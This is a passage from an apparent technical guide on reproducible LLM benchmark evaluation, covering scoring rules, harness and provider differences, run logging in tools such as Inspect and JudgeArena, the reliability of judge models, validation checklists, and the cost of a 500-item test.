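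The scoring rule belongs in the record, as the version history shows. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced partial credit with the all-or-nothing rule. Each question has about 10.5 criteria, so an agent that meets each one 95% of the time, independently, would fully satisfy only 58% of the questions (0.95^10.5). The rule also magnifies the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly fails 2% of criteria would reject 19% of perfect answers.

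In October, the company changed the judge from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Luna, introduced the five votes and reworded 127 criteria, all at once. It also added "AA" to the benchmark's name, a sign that scores from before and after the change should not be compared. Measuring how much each change affected the scores would require regrading the same stored answers several times.

Publishing test items and their solutions makes it possible for agents to copy the answers. Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions, another part of the same index, are public, so a model has to check every passing attempt for copying. The 132 tasks of FrontierCode-AA 2.0, also in the index, are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An evaluator with private items can at least publish a hash of their text, which lets anyone who later gets access confirm that the items haven't changed.

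### Where harnesses and providers differ

Even a simple test can exist in several versions. Epoch AI compared four implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the other. Two included an instruction to think step by step, and one added a system prompt that varied by model.

These differences had little measurable effect on a modern reasoning model. The average score of gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures, but one run on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores matched independent runs.

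Agent tests leave more room for differences. Changing the scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. On tau-bench, in which a second model plays the user, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own programming interface and the OpenAI-compatible one that most harnesses use.

Some provider faults don't show up in a record of the request settings. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, the requested reasoning effort never arrived correctly, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Other hosts cut answers off well below their advertised length limit. Evaluators therefore need to check the responses too, for example by comparing how many reasoning tokens the model uses at each effort level.

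### What current tools record

Inspect, UK AISI's harness, writes a log of every run by default. The fields in *inspect_ai.log* include the task version, item IDs, settings for the system under test and the judge, package versions, start and finish times, and the number of items the scorer left unscored. The log also identifies the commit, or saved version of the code, and flags any uncommitted changes. Without that flag, readers couldn't tell that the code that ran might differ from the commit.

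Inspect keeps each item's conversation and final answer. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, by default it stores the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, but users can choose to store them all. It also keeps request IDs for most providers, which help when asking a provider about a particular answer. If someone corrects a score by hand, the log can record the old score, who changed it and why.

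UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that turns a log into a configuration file for repeating the run. The repeat run still depends on the harness version. For example, UK AISI's changelog lists a fix for a bug in which users set stored answers never to expire, but Inspect read them back from its logs as expiring after a week.

According to EleutherAI's current documentation, the Language Model Evaluation Harness includes the commit, details of the computing environment and information about the tokenizer with its results. Its tasks have version numbers, and EleutherAI publishes their prompts. The harness saves each item's input and output only if the user selects that option, as *EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness* (2025) describes. The option is worth selecting because anyone with the saved answers can look for scoring faults without running the model again. They could have found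 one in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, where a new parsing rule raised the English score from 0 to 50%, according to a 2024 entry in EleutherAI's *Releases*.

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), a newer tool built for LLM judging, puts AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, its multilingual version m-Arena-Hard and MT-Bench under one interface with interchangeable judges. Each run saves the exact command, all settings including defaults, software versions, the commit, and hashes of the judge prompt and the selection of items. Two runs with different prompt hashes used different judge prompts, even if the prompts differed by only one character.

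Their sample record gives enough detail for a reader to work out how the win rate was calculated. It lists 30 comparisons, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts, and a win rate of 0.143. That equals (3 + 1) / 28, so the software counts a tie as half a win and leaves out missing verdicts. Counting the missing verdicts as losses would give 0.133, and counting them as wins would give 0.200.

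JudgeArena's metadata isn't always enough to reconstruct an evaluation fully, because hosted models change and GPU calculations vary. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section, although they write elsewhere that the metadata is sufficient. The documented fields also omit the type of GPU and the company that answered a request sent through OpenRouter. JudgeArena's scores aren't comparable with the benchmarks' published leaderboards because it uses its own judge prompt.

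### Stress-testing the judge

An evaluation can be completely recorded and still use a bad judge. RAND, a US research organisation, released the *Judge Reliability Harness* in February 2026 to test judges before people rely on them. It has a model edit answers with known labels, then checks whether the judge gives the expected verdict. Some edits, such as paraphrasing, shouldn't change the verdict, while others reverse the correct label.

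The accompanying paper reports tests of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives their average accuracy on student essays scored from 1 to 6 (PERSUADE) and on two sets of yes-or-no safety judgements.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer submitted repeatedly | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Changed layout, range of three tests | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
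| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Answer rewritten to reverse the label | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

*Judge Reliability Harness* concludes that layout changes disturb judges more than wording changes do. The HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but the FORTRESS results suggest the opposite. On the essays, the judges did about as well after layout changes as on unchanged answers, if the repetition test used the same measure of accuracy. Their low accuracy on the essays probably reflects how hard it is to match an exact grade on a six-point scale.

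Judges did worst on FORTRESS, where they recognised reversed answers only half the time, no better than guessing. Faulty edits may explain some of this. In another test, on transcripts of agents' work, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts that a model had altered to break the rules.

The samples are also very small, with ten items per test according to the paper. At 50% accuracy, the standard error for one judge is 16 points. In the agent test, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and the other three judges each caught 14, a difference of three transcripts. The tool is useful for finding gross faults on an evaluator's own material, but these results are too imprecise to rank the judges. They are also hard to repeat exactly, because the most accurate judge appears in the paper as both Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4.1 Maverick.

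### Two checklists for judges

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol for use before deploying a judge. Evaluators should report kappa or a similar measure, show the judge every pair of responses in both orders, and repeat the test at least three times at temperature zero with caching off, because stored replies would make the judge look perfectly repeatable. They should use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Finally, if test-retest reliability is above 0.95, they should confirm that position bias is below 0.10.

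Yang and colleagues propose a minimal audit trail to accompany each reported result. It covers some of the same ground.

| Requirement | Norman and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement corrected for chance | Yes | No |
| Both orders of each pair | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated verdicts | At least three runs | Error correlation, for juries |
| Two contrasting benchmarks | Yes | No |
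| Padding test for length bias | No | Yes |
| Ties, unreadable verdicts and fallback rule | No | Yes |
| Raw outputs | No | Yes, for debates |
| Paired significance tests | No | Yes |
| Dated model versions, provider and run dates | No | No |

The lists differ mainly because Norman and colleagues want to know whether a judge is fit for use, while Yang and colleagues want readers to be able to trace where a result came from. The two teams also disagree about length bias, but a padding test takes little enough effort to be worth keeping.

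The last step of Norman and colleagues' protocol is too narrow. It would miss a judge with a reliability of 0.94 and a large position bias. It would also miss MiniMax M2.7, whose verdicts flipped on 18% of MT-Bench pairs even though its position bias was only 0.020. Reporting the position flip rate for every judge would identify both.

Neither list includes the model's exact version. Norman and colleagues publish the identifiers they used, but only 2 of the 13 identifiers for closed judges contain a date, and one of the others is the alias gpt-4o. An evaluator should therefore use both lists and add a row for the exact version. The evaluator should also check the judge against human labels from the actual task, because neither list requires this.

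### An archived judge or a stronger one?

An evaluator can download an open-weight judge and keep it. A model with 31 billion parameters is about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The evaluator also needs to save the tokenizer, the template that formats conversations and the serving software, since a change in any of these can change the verdicts. An evaluator who rents the same model from a hosting company loses much of this control. Norman and colleagues accessed seven of their eight open judges through one such company.

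A provider can withdraw a hosted judge model. Lushtaku and colleagues note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which m-Arena-Hard used as its default judge. Once a judge is withdrawn, nobody can add a new system to the old ranking on the same terms.

How much less accurate an open judge is than a hosted one depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the best open judge's kappa was 0.025 lower than the best hosted judge's on MT-Bench and 0.018 lower on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, where the verdicts depend on correctness, it was 0.155 lower. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts differed from 4.4% of JudgeBench's labels, while those of MiniMax M2.7, the open judge with the highest raw agreement, differed from 13.2%. Newer models have since replaced both.

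Lushtaku and colleagues report that their open judges match or outperform closed ones. On English votes from Chatbot Arena's successor, the open Gemma 4 31B and the closed Gemini 3.1 Flash both had a kappa of 0.17, and GPT-5.4 nano, also closed, had 0.11. But these closed models are small and cheap, so the comparison doesn't show that an open judge can match the strongest closed ones. The kappas are low partly because the competing systems were close in quality. The team's own regrading of 200 items reached only 0.2. That is still higher than any judge's kappa in the paper's table, although the team describes the judges as outperforming it.

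Freezing the judge model keeps scores comparable, but the systems it grades keep improving. Eventually it may be unable to assess their answers accurately, and its scores will stop rising or will reward the wrong things. Regularly upgrading a hosted judge can avoid this, but scores from before and after each upgrade are no longer directly comparable.

For a one-off test that depends on fine judgements of correctness, the strongest available judge is the better choice, if the evaluator keeps the raw answers. For a score that people will track over years, it makes sense to run both an archived judge and a hosted one. The archived judge keeps scores comparable over time, and the hosted judge provides a check on whether those scores are still valid. If the two begin to disagree about which systems are improving, either the hosted judge has changed or the archived one is no longer good enough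 to grade newer systems. Regrading an anchor set and collecting some new human labels can show which.

### What a 500-item test costs

Suppose each judgement takes 1,500 input tokens (the judge prompt, the question and two answers) and 200 output tokens. The table uses the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues give for Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model GPT-oss 120B.

| Design for 500 items | Judgements | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-oss 120B |
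|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict per item | 500 | $6.25 | $0.17 |
| Both orders | 1,000 | $12.50 | $0.35 |
| Both orders, three runs | 3,000 | $37.50 | $1.04 |
| Both orders, three runs, three judge prompts | 9,000 | $112.50 | $3.11 |

These estimates are realistic for judges that answer briefly. Lushtaku and colleagues paid $0.25 to $0.47 per 1,000 judgements for five of the seven judges they ran with their own prompt, and just over $4 for the other two. Judges that reason at length cost much more. At 3,000 output tokens per judgement, the largest design would cost about $740 with Claude Opus 4.6.

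Varying the test prompt costs more than varying the judge prompt, because the system has to generate new answers. At GPT-5.4's prices, 500 answers with 300 input tokens and 700 output tokens each cost about $6, and answering every item under five prompts costs $28. Judging all 2,500 answers in both orders with Claude Opus 4.6 adds $62.50. Randomly assigning one of the five prompts to each item avoids the extra expense.

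Human labels cost far more than any of this. The 30 hours of work estimated earlier for three people to label 200 items would cost $900 at $30 an hour, or $4,500 for specialists at $150 an hour.

A sensible plan would run both judges on all 500 items in both orders, and use the stronger judge on 100 of them to test repeated runs and two alternative judge prompts. This costs about $28, including the system's answers. Most of the remaining budget should go to human labels, because they are the only part that can show whether the judge is right. In agent tests, running the agent several times can cost more than everything else.

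Storage is cheap by comparison. The 500 answers and 9,000 verdicts of the largest design in the table would fill about 9 megabytes, although agent logs can reach several gigabytes.
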